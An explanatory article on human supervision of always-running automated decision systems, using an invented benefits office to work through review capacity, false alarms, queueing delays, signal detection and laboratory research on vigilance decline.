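# Human oversight of automated decision systems that run continuously: exceptions, workload and missed errors

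## What a supervisor of an always-running decision system does

Supervisors of an automated decision system watch it, correct its errors and can stop it. Such software approves benefit payments, raises alarms at hospital bedsides and blocks suspicious card transactions. Much of it runs day and night and decides far more cases than its staff could read, so supervisors mainly see the cases it passes to them.

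Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, and they met it earlier in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define it as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. The name comes from an analogy with a boss who gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary. Sheridan and Hennessy add that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything in it at once, and might be unable to consider it all even with full access.

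### A claim in a benefits office

In this invented example, a benefits office uses software that settles 10,000 claims a day. At two in the morning, a hospital porter with two jobs applies for help with his rent. The software checks his identity, looks up his earnings in payroll records, compares his rent with the local ceiling and calculates an award. One of his employers filed its payroll late, so two months' wages appear in a single month and put his income above the limit. On its own, the software would refuse him, but the office has added a separate rule that compares each month's earnings with the month before. The rule detects the increase and sends the claim to a queue.

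A caseworker opens the flagged case the next morning. She sees the proposed refusal, the reason for the flag and the payroll entries. She can let the refusal stand, ask the applicant for payslips, or award the money.

The caseworker is a *supervisor*, a person who watches an automated system and may correct, override or stop it. The porter's claim is an *exception*, a case or event that the system, or a set of rules around it, passes to a person instead of settling it. If the caseworker awards the money, her decision is an *override* because it replaces or cancels the system's output.

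Suppose a cleaner applies the same night, and his employer credits him with a colleague's hours every month. His figures are wrong but steady, so no rule fires, and the software refuses him within minutes without a caseworker opening the claim. Even if the queue is in perfect order, the office does not find out about the mistake unless he appeals or somebody samples the refusals.

### Who acts first, and when a person looks

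In aviation, *management by consent* means that the system acts only after a person approves, and *management by exception* means that it acts unless a person steps in. The benefits office uses both. The porter's refusal waits for the caseworker's approval, which is management by consent. The cleaner's refusal goes out automatically, which is a rather pure form of management by exception because the people who might step in have no particular reason to look.

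In *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, in which the system asks before acting, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. By contrast, Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, quotes a 1972 paper by Sinaiko, who saw operators leave most of the work of assignment to a computer when loads were light and override it much more often when loads were heavy. Both findings may be right, since the survey recorded preferences and Sinaiko described behaviour on a different task. Still, his observation is evidence against assuming that busy operators will readily hand over control.

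The two terms don't specify when a person checks the system's work or what they check. A caseworker can approve each decision before it takes effect. A duty officer can watch incoming claims, outgoing refusals and the length of the queue on a screen, and intervene if something seems wrong. A manager can review the figures at the end of each month, such as refusal rates by district, appeals won and money paid in error.

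Policy papers have their own labels for roughly these positions. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) describes a human *in the loop* as someone who influences every decision cycle and a human *on the loop* as someone who monitors and steps in only when needed. A human *in command* helps define the conditions under which the system operates and how to evaluate it. The manager who reads the monthly totals is closest to the last role, but only if she can then change the rules.

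A supervisor who approves each decision can stop a wrong refusal before it reaches anyone, but this creates a bottleneck. Methnani and colleagues point out that the supervisor may also lack the information or the available courses of action to influence every decision. A duty officer can oversee more decisions, provided that she keeps track of the system and its surroundings and trusts it about as much as it deserves. She will rarely intervene if she trusts it too much, and will intervene too often if she trusts it too little. Monthly totals come too late to help a porter whose rent is due on Friday, but they may be the only place to see a pattern across claims, such as a run of successful appeals involving one employer.

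None of these positions guarantees meaningful oversight on its own. A caseworker who approves each refusal as soon as the page loads is in the loop by any definition. *Meaningful human oversight* requires someone who has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them.

### Sheridan's five tasks

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of five tasks. In the table below, the middle column follows Sheridan and Hennessy's account, and the right-hand column applies it to the benefits office.

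| Task | What the supervisor does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decides what the computer should control and when to shut it down | Chooses which kinds of claim the software may settle alone |
| Instructing | Programs those plans into the computer | Enters income limits and flagging rules |
| Monitoring | Watches normal operation and makes small adjustments | Follows refusal rates and the queue, and shifts a threshold slightly |
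| Intervening | Breaks into automatic control to stop a task, handle a fault or make a repair | Overrides a refusal or halts a batch of letters |
| Learning | Draws on experience to plan better | Works out from appeals why certain refusals were wrong |

The tasks affect one another at different speeds. Monitoring and minor adjustment feed into each other almost at once. An intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning feeds into planning only at long intervals. Sheridan and Hennessy also list four conditions of a process: starting or stopping, running normally, running with a fault, and standing idle for maintenance, repair or lack of demand. They note that planning is primarily for starting and stopping.

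An always-running system rarely starts, stops or sits idle, so its supervisors lose the usual occasions for planning. When a factory closes for the weekend, its engineers have time to ask whether Monday's settings are right, but the benefits software runs without such a break. Instructing also shrinks, to editing a rule set that is already processing claims. The effect on learning is less clear. A caseworker learns something about the software from every override, but learning is supposed to feed planning, and if nobody has set aside time to plan, the lesson stays with that caseworker. Monitoring and intervening don't shrink, and may well fill the hours that the other tasks leave, because the queue refills all night.

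This is an inference from the scheme, and Sheridan and Hennessy did not measure it. They had power plants, aircraft and factory robots in mind, and the scheme does not prevent an office from scheduling time for planning. Automation also does not always reduce planning. Bainbridge cites a study in which Johannsen and Rouse asked pilots about flying with an autopilot. In abnormal environmental conditions the pilots reported planning in less depth, presumably because the autopilot was handling the conditions for them. In emergencies with the aircraft itself they reported more planning, and Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot had freed them from steering to think about other things. Automation can therefore give a supervisor time to think, but whether she keeps that time depends on what other work she has to do.

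### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the two tasks it prepares them least well to do. She wrote mainly about the process industries, with some examples from the flight deck.

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how a designer who thinks of operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Their two kinds of task are to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced.

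Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skills decay without use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching an automated plant may correct it as a novice would, making the process swing above and below its target. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for running a process, because people build a working understanding of it only by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

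Bainbridge observed in "Ironies of Automation" that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm has had no time to do this and, if speed matters, must act on minimum information. Because something has already gone wrong, the job is also harder than usual, and the operator needs more skill and a lighter load than average. Automation has tended to leave operators with less skill and a heavier load.

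Of the supervisor's two tasks, Bainbridge thought monitoring raised the worse problem, even though it looks easier. Citing vigilance studies, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore use an automatic alarm to do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

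The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person, takes more dimensions into account and applies more precise criteria, so no person can check in real time that it is applying its rules correctly. The monitor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to overrule them. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". *The ironies of human factors (2025)* restates how the two halves of her argument connect, saying that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be useless if required to take over. Bainbridge's final irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

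Only part of this applies to a benefits office. Caseworkers don't need an operator's manual skills, and a refusal can usually wait ten minutes while someone reads it. They also don't stare at a screen on which nothing happens. Bainbridge acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms throughout the day get plenty of practice at thinking about the process. Caseworkers with a steady supply of exceptions may stay sharp in the same way, but they see few ordinary claims. They may slowly forget what a correct ordinary decision looks like, which would make it harder to spot a wrong one like the cleaner's.

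In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge asks who notices when an alarm system isn't working. The same question applies to the office's flagging rules, because nothing alerts the supervisor when they miss a claim. Bainbridge also warns that automatic control can hide a failure until it is past controlling, and so argues that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Wrong refusals are hard to notice in the same way, because the letters look exactly like correct ones.

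Bainbridge based the paper on other people's studies and cases she knew, not on an experiment of her own. One case was a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Later reviewers mostly agree with her. Barry Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, attributes her ironies to people being integral to such systems, so that removing the operator does not remove the potential for human error. Gordon Baxter and colleagues, in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, reviewed case studies and found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the old ironies remained and new ones had appeared in cloud computing, where cheap resources can tempt developers to bypass company procedures. They acknowledge that published cases cannot show how widespread these problems are.

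### Terms for what goes wrong

*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes how automation moved people from performing tasks to supervising them, and groups the resulting difficulties as the out-of-the-loop phenomenon. The terms for these difficulties overlap, and writers do not always distinguish them.

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. A duty officer who would catch an odd refusal at nine o'clock may miss a similar one at eleven.

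*Automation complacency* means checking a usually reliable system less than its errors warrant. For example, a caseworker stops opening payslips because she has found the software right so many times. This can happen even when she is wide awake and at the start of her shift.

*Automation bias* means following an automated output despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the caseworker opens the payslips, sees that the porter's income is under the limit, and still confirms the refusal. In the cleaner's case, a colleague comes across his claim and assumes nothing is wrong because it has no flag.

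A *false alarm* is a flag or alarm on a case that needs no action. After many false alarms, people respond to alerts more slowly or weakly, which is called *alert fatigue*. If most jumps in earnings turn out to be genuine overtime that the software handled correctly, caseworkers learn to clear those flags quickly, and they clear the porter's flag just as quickly.

*Situation awareness* is knowing what the system is doing, why, and what will happen next. A caseworker who does not know that a colleague changed an income threshold overnight has lost some situation awareness. In the pilot survey, 78.2% of respondents reported that automation had surprised them, which suggests that trained professionals also lose situation awareness.

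*Workload* is the demand that a task places on a person's time and attention. *Cognitive strain* is the mental effort, fatigue and overload that the person feels as a result. Someone with little to do can still feel strain from monitoring, which Bainbridge described as "very boring but very responsible". Automation can add workload as well as remove it. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. In the benefits office, the caseworkers' workload depends first on how many claims the rules send them and how long each one takes to read properly.

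## The arithmetic of review capacity

A team of caseworkers can review every case properly only if the total time the reviews take fits within the time the team has. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes this condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time one case takes at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available at that depth. The same condition limits how many systems one person can run.

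When V × L exceeds C, reviewers must leave some cases unread or read each one less thoroughly. Either way, the probability *d* that they detect an error falls. If the system is wrong in a share *p* of cases, V × p × (1 − d) errors escape. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive, 2% are wrong, and reviewers detect 80% of the errors. They catch 16 and miss 4. If the volume doubles with no new staff and detection falls to 50%, they catch 20 and miss 20. Misses have risen fivefold, but a manager who counts only the errors caught sees an improvement. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they observe, and here they observe only V × p × d of them.

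Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. He cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. One would expect promoted examiners to be better at the job, so the loss of time is a plausible cause. Patent examiners don't supervise software, however, and the finding doesn't show how steeply detection falls in other work.

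C depends on management as well as on the reviewers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count available time and resources among the organisational conditions of oversight, separately from the overseer's skill and motivation. Hiring raises C, but a load that grows by a percentage each year eventually catches up. By Naito's formula, if an office's load grows 30% a year, doubling its capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Naito limits the argument to fields where anyone may submit material, such as patents and court filings. A benefits office has a more limited pool of claimants, so its load may not grow that way.

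### The benefits office in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. The office's software settles 10,000 claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong. The flagging rules pick out 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

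Of the 575 flags, 80 (13.9%) are real errors. At 10 minutes each, reviewing all the flags would take about 96 hours a day. The office has four reviewers who can each read for six hours a day, for a total of 24 hours, or 2.5 minutes per flag. It would need 16 reviewers to spend 10 minutes on every flag.

Suppose the reviewers hurry through the whole queue and catch 70% of the 80 errors in it. They correct 56 and miss 24. Another 20 wrong decisions were never flagged, so 44 of the 100 errors go uncorrected. The porter's refusal is in the queue and has a fair chance of being corrected, but no reviewer sees the cleaner's because it was never flagged.

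The reviewers could instead give 144 claims the full 10 minutes and leave 431 unread. If they chose those claims at random, they would catch at most about 20 errors. Reading every claim for 2.5 minutes therefore catches more, as long as it detects more than a quarter of the errors. Reading quickly can be a sensible response to a queue that is too long, but nobody should describe it as a proper review of every flagged case.

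The example also leaves out the errors reviewers can introduce. They see 495 correct decisions a day, and if they overturn more than about 11% of them, they add more errors than the 56 they remove. The two kinds of error may differ in seriousness, since wrongly overturning a refusal costs the office money, but the porter may lose his home if reviewers wrongly uphold one.

Making the software more accurate would shorten the queue only slightly, because most of the decisions this office reviews are correct. If the software made half as many errors, the rules would still flag 5% of correct decisions, and the queue would fall only from 575 to about 538. If the software made as many errors as it does now but the rules flagged 2.5% of correct decisions, the queue would fall to about 328.

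*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) assumes much better flags. It simulates checks on food assistance in the United States, in which an experienced reviewer looks at a case before the state pays. The simulation uses federal records of real payment errors, but the flags are hypothetical. It assumes that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the file, that 80% of its flags would be real errors, that a reviewer would need five minutes per flag, and that the review would correct 80% of the errors it covered.

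Under those assumptions, bringing a state's error rate below a federal penalty threshold cost about seven times as much at the median with a statistical risk score alone as with flags and the risk score combined. If 80% of flags in the invented office were real, its 80 detectable errors would come with only 20 false alarms. Four reviewers could spend 10 minutes on each of the 100 flags and have time left over. Whether the office meets the capacity condition depends on the share of flags that are real, which Chohlas-Wood holds at 80% even when varying how many errors the AI detects.

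### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory explains why most of the office's flags are false. It applies to any detector, human or mechanical, that must sort ambiguous cases into signal (here, wrong decisions) and noise (right ones). The flagging rules measure how much evidence of a mistake each claim contains, such as a jump in monthly earnings. Wrong decisions tend to have more of this evidence than right ones, but the two groups overlap because earnings can also jump when someone works a lot of overtime.

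*Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well the detector separates the two groups. The basic model assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d′ as the distance between their means in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the detector does no better than chance. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence at which the detector raises a flag. Lowering it catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. Moving the criterion does not change sensitivity, which improves only with better evidence or better use of it.

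The office's rules detect errors well. They flag 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5. Most of the flags are still false, because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, and 5% of the large group is far more than 80% of the small one. If 10% of decisions were wrong, the same rules would produce 800 real flags and 450 false ones per 10,000 decisions, so 64% of flags would be real. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns that when events are rare, false alarms may outnumber correct flags even if the false-positive rate looks low.

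The best criterion depends on the base rate and on the costs and benefits of each outcome, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. In its simplest form, the detector should raise a flag when the evidence is β times likelier for a wrong decision than for a right one, where

β = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error).

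With 1% of decisions wrong, the first part of the formula is 99. If a missed error did no more harm than a false alarm, the rules should flag only claims whose evidence is at least 99 times as likely if the decision is wrong as if it is right. The evidence must be stronger when errors are rarer. An office should flag claims on weaker evidence only if missed errors do much more harm, to it or its claimants, than wasted reviews.

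The caseworker also looks for errors, and she already knows whether the rules flagged the claim. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person with such an aid does best by using two criteria, a lower one for flagged cases and a higher one for the rest. In the benefits office, about one in seven flagged decisions is wrong, compared with one in 471 unflagged decisions. If wrongly overturning a decision is as bad as wrongly upholding one, she should overturn a flagged decision on evidence that is about 6 times as likely if the decision is wrong as if it is right. For an unflagged decision, the ratio should be 470. These figures assume that what she finds in the file is independent of what triggered the flag.

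So the colleague who came across the cleaner's claim and was reassured by the missing flag was partly right, because a missing flag is evidence that a decision is correct. Automation bias lies in giving that evidence too much weight, or in not looking at the payslips because of it. This complicates training supervisors to avoid the bias.

A caseworker with two minutes per file may miss errors because she cannot tell wrong refusals from right ones, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or she may notice a discrepancy but let it go because the last ten turned out to be overtime, which is a shift in criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) draws this distinction for language models that judge other systems' recommendations, but it matters for people too. More time per case addresses lost sensitivity but may do little for someone who has stopped believing the flags. A record of the errors she catches is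 not enough to tell the two problems apart, because it leaves out how often she overturns correct decisions.

### Sending more cases and catching fewer errors

A manager worried about the 20 unflagged errors might loosen the rules so that more claims reach a person. The table below compares three settings for the same office, with the same 24 hours of review a day. The detection rates are assumptions.

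| Flags per day | Real errors among them | Minutes per case | Share detected | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 7.2 | 90% | 54 | 46 |
| 575 | 80 | 2.5 | 70% | 56 | 44 |
| 2,000 | 95 | 0.7 | 40% | 38 | 62 |

Sensitivity is roughly 2.5 at all three settings, so the rules distinguish wrong decisions from right ones equally well in each, and only the criterion differs. The loosest setting sends 95 of the 100 errors to reviewers but leaves them 43 seconds per case, and they catch 18 fewer errors than with 575 flags.

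The drop at 2,000 flags doesn't depend on those exact detection rates. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search. The chance of having found an error after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If 2.5 minutes gives 70% detection, κ is about 2.1 minutes. Detection would then be about 97% with 200 flags and 29% with 2,000, and reviewers would catch 58, 56 and 28 errors in the three queues. They would now catch slightly more errors with the shortest queue than with the middle one, so a manager can't use the example to choose between those two, but the longest is a bad choice under either set of assumptions.

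If the software sorted the 2,000 flags by risk, reviewers could read the top 575 as before and ignore the rest, and the extra flags would do no harm. The loss therefore comes from spreading attention evenly over cases of unequal risk. But an office that ignores 1,425 flags has in effect returned to the stricter setting, and it may find an ignored flag harder to defend than a claim it never flagged.

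Research on *learning to defer* provides some support for the pattern. In this approach, a system learns both to decide cases and to choose which ones to hand to a person. The basic rule is to hand over a case when the person is more likely than the system to be right. Earlier methods treated the person's accuracy as fixed. If that accuracy falls during a shift, the system should hand over different cases at the end of the shift than at the start.

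*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. This means more false alarms, but it does not show that the radiologists missed more cancers. In the benefits office, tired reviewers might similarly overturn correct decisions. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling dataset who had passed its attention checks but lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session. Mou and colleagues selected these nine for their decline, so the result shows that such declines happen but not how often.

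Their own method estimates a person's current reliability from recent right and wrong answers and adjusts what it hands over to them. In simulations with experts whose accuracy drifted, it beat methods that did not account for change over time. But it requires feedback on whether the expert was right, which in a benefits office may take months and require an appeal.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates a reviewer whose accuracy depends on the number of cases already handled. Accuracy rises to a peak and then declines, and only the cases that the system hands over add to the fatigue. On four sets of images, dividing the cases between person and machine gave higher accuracy than leaving them all to either one. The fatigue curves are assumptions based on psychological research and were not measured in working reviewers.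 The machine was also weak by the benefits office's standards, with about 65% accuracy on one of the four sets, which left a person more room to improve the results.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for 25 reviews and then tires. When the reviewer saw every action a coding agent took, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only 64% of all actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports a comparison in which selective escalation detected about 15% more than blanket review at a false-positive rate of 1%, but warns that the gain may not hold at other thresholds.

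In the table above, detection falls because each case gets less time, while Zhang and colleagues and Turan assume that reviewers tire as cases accumulate. A real office probably has both problems, and a longer queue makes both worse. If reviewers kept their accuracy under load, the argument for holding cases back would be much weaker.

### Delay before the limit

Even a team that meets the capacity condition can leave people waiting a long time. Claims arrive at uneven intervals, and some take longer to read than others, so a queue forms whenever several difficult ones come in close together. If the team has little spare time, it clears the queue slowly.

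Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue &amp; AI*, model a review team as a queue with a single server. *Utilisation*, written ρ, is the work that arrives divided by the work the team can do in the same time, and it must stay below 1 or waiting times grow without limit. The average wait before a review starts is

ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time,

where c² measures how much review times vary. When c² is 1, a common textbook assumption, the middle part equals 1. At 80% utilisation a claim then waits four review times and takes one more for the review itself, so the whole delay is five. At 95% it is 20. With 10-minute reviews, a rise of 15 percentage points in utilisation has turned a delay of 50 minutes into one of 3 hours and 20 minutes. At 99% it would be nearly 17 hours of working time.

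With 575 flags at 10 minutes each, the benefits office has a utilisation of about 4, so the backlog would grow by 431 claims a day. Cutting each review to 2.5 minutes would lower utilisation to 1, which is still too high. Lowering it to 0.8 would require two-minute reviews. Planning for full use of reviewers' time therefore guarantees either a growing backlog or reviews shorter than planned.

The single-server model is a simplification here, because four people reading in parallel don't behave exactly like one person who reads four times as fast. The formula also assumes that the team is always working, but the software produces flags all night and the reviewers don't start until morning. The porter's claim, flagged at two in the morning, waits for hours no matter how low the daytime utilisation is.

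Variable task times lengthen waits because an occasional very long case delays every case behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual work, which takes an hour on average and varies little, with work that software drafts and a person checks. The checked drafts take 0.85 hours on average, but the checker misses some errors, which come back as long repairs. When 0.6 tasks arrive per hour, their formula gives an average wait of about 50 minutes for manual work and 60 minutes for software-assisted work. Software-assisted work has shorter waits only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the manual team is then close to its limit. In the benefits office, the long repairs would be appeals. If the same four people handle them, the errors they miss in March will leave them less time for reviewing in June.

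Congestion also changes which cases a sensible reviewer opens. Every minute spent on one claim delays all the claims behind it, so checking causes more total delay when the queue is long. In the model, reviewers respond by raising the level of suspicion at which they check a draft. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common, this threshold rose from a perceived error risk of about 11% to about 33%. Reviewers thus let more doubtful work through when more of the work was wrong. The model assumes that reviewers weigh their time correctly, so this can happen without carelessness or bias.

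### When a check pays

A check that takes *k* minutes and finds any error present is worth making when the error rate is higher than *k* divided by the number of minutes lost to an escaped error. If a check takes 10 minutes and an escaped error takes 600 minutes to put right, checking is worthwhile when more than one case in 60 is wrong. The error rate must be higher to justify a check that misses some errors, or one that finds errors that take a long time to repair even when caught.

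The rule sets very different thresholds for the benefits office's two groups of claims. Among flagged claims, where 13.9% of decisions are wrong, a 10-minute check is worthwhile if an escaped error does harm equivalent to more than about 72 minutes of review time. Among unflagged claims, the threshold is about 4,700 minutes, or 79 hours. Checking all 9,425 unflagged claims would take nearly 1,600 hours a day and find 20 errors. The office therefore has a reason not to check the cleaner's claim, provided that it has properly counted the harm of refusing it.

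The office will often set the price of an error too low, because it pays for the check while the cleaner bears most of the harm from a mistake, through rent arrears or a lost flat. If only one wrongly refused person in ten appeals, an office that counts only its own appeal costs will price each error at a tenth of the cost of an appeal and leave out the harm to the applicant. The rule is only as good as that price, and setting it means deciding whose losses to include.

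Lijo derives a more exact version from a search model in which the first minutes of checking are the most productive. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate exceeds κ / (c − R), where c is the loss from an escaped error and R is the time needed to repair one that the reviewer finds. With κ at 5 minutes, c at 600 and R at 10, the threshold is about 0.85%. A worker who knows the true error rate and checks accordingly lets errors through at the threshold rate however bad the software is, because worse software gets longer checks. Improving the software therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the software's error rate drops below the threshold and checking stops.

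Underestimating the software's error rate loses more time than overestimating it. With the same figures, a worker who believes the software makes a tenth of its real errors spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task, but ends up 33.5 minutes worse off once the escaped errors are counted. This assumes the software is bad enough to justify some checking even at the error rate the worker believes. A worker who believes it makes ten times its real errors loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the effect of underestimating errors on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafts contained errors ten times less often than they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

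An office also needs evidence before it stops checking a class of claims. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a threshold of one in 500, it must audit about 1,500 claims and find no errors. For any low threshold, the number of claims required is about three divided by the threshold.

### The figures an office would have to measure

An office could measure most of the numbers in the example but might not have them. The queue alone provides few of them, because it contains only what the rules flagged.

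| Assumption | Value in the example | What would supply a real figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all decisions that are wrong | 1% | A thorough re-check of a random sample, flagged or not |
| Share of wrong decisions the rules flag | 80% | The same sample, with enough unflagged claims in it |
| Share of right decisions the rules flag | 5% | Results of reviewed flags, if the reviews are accurate |
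| Time for a proper review | 10 minutes | Timed reviews, compared with a thorough re-check |
| Detection as the queue grows | 90%, 70%, 40% | Cases with known answers, reviewed under different loads |
| Arrival pattern and spread of review times | Random arrivals, c² of 1 | Time stamps, including time spent on appeals |
| Cost of an escaped error | Left open | Follow-up of affected people, including those who did not appeal |

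Review time is the easiest figure to obtain. Chohlas-Wood reports that experienced caseworkers in one state spent under 5 minutes per case when they checked only earned and unearned income. In timing exercises, broader reviews took about 7.5 minutes. The 10 minutes in the example is therefore of the right order, but a review time means little without a record of what the reviewer missed.

Of the missing measurements, the most important is how well reviewers detect errors under load, because the argument for sending them fewer cases depends on it and real errors are so rare that an office would wait a long time to see a pattern. The software's accuracy is no substitute for these measurements. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed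 human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 10,000 claims a day, that difference would be 960 reviews.

Estimating the base rate requires checking a sample of claims that nobody had reason to suspect, which is expensive. In the example, 1,000 unflagged claims would contain about two errors. American states already do something similar for food assistance. Each month they draw a random sample of households, re-examine their files, interview them again and collect new information. Chohlas-Wood's simulation depends on those records. But the sample includes only households that receive benefits, so it would miss applicants whom the system had wrongly refused, such as the porter or the cleaner.

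## Laboratory experiments on noticing errors

The detection rates in the benefits office example were assumptions, but psychologists have measured real ones since the 1940s. In an experiment, researchers know which signals or outputs are wrong, so they can count the ones people miss, which an office can rarely do. Early experiments used displays on which very little happened, while recent ones ask people to check an AI system's finished work.

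### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why airborne radar operators in the British air force were missing German submarines. He examined their working conditions and then reproduced them in a laboratory (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Participants watched a clock hand move in regular steps round a plain white background and had to report its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate fell by about 10 to 15% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly.

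Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, participants watched a similar clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double jumps and responded more slowly to the light as the session went on. A 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced both problems.

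Radar operators in the 1940s had no software to help them, but a later study for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, simulated a radar display for a highly automated future control room. Twenty-six men and 26 women each watched 16 targets for two hours, looking for a particular change in the letters and numbers on the screen. They took longer to notice the changes as the session went on, with no significant difference between the sexes. The result concerns delay, which is less serious than a miss if the supervisor can still act in time. The watch was also rather busy, with ten changes every half-hour.

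The familiar curve, which drops steeply in the first half-hour, describes a group's performance. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individual results rarely follow it closely, and that some experiments find no decline. An office that took everyone off the screen after 30 minutes would relieve some people too early and others too late.

### Exhaustion or boredom

Studies have found that vigilance tasks impose a substantial workload, even though a task like watching a clock hand looks restful. Grier (2003) argues that this counts against the older explanation for the decline in performance, which was that low arousal made observers drowsy. The finding fits better with observers running short of mental resources.

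Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews develop the argument in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). Ultrasound measurements show that blood flow in the brain changes as performance falls during vigilance tasks. People also become less engaged and more distressed during these tasks, especially when the tasks are harder. Warm and his co-authors apply this to most systems that need human monitoring, particularly those with automated parts. If they are right, managers should not treat monitoring a screen as light work, even on a quiet night shift.

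The rival explanation is that the task is so dull that people withdraw their attention and think about something else. Hemmerich and colleagues list several findings that support this. Participants did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and they reported more stray thoughts as a session went on. They did better when the task was more varied or engaging. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025) cites a large military sample in which performance fell and mind-wandering rose during a 20-minute test. This does not show that wandering thoughts caused the errors, since tired people may also find it harder to keep their minds on a task.

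Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Performance tends to decline more steeply when the task is harder or the observer is short of sleep, which is consistent with watching using up a limited resource. But a telephone call restored the performance of Mackworth's observers, and it is hard to see how a call could replenish that resource. If the observers had simply been bored, urging them to try harder should have had some effect.

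Some researchers combine the two and expect the best performance at a moderate load. One study found that performance declined markedly at low and high loads but not at moderate ones, though later work has not always replicated this. Others think that mental resources stay constant but people gradually lose control over where they direct them. A related view is that people keep weighing the task, not necessarily consciously, against whatever else they could be doing, and have little reason to keep looking if signals are rare. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards improved performance only briefly, so a bonus for each error found may not keep a duty officer alert through a night shift.

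For the benefits office, the dispute matters most when a manager wants to change the reviewers' work. Adding a second task might help a bored reviewer but harm an exhausted one. A break should help both, so it is the safer choice while the theory is unsettled.

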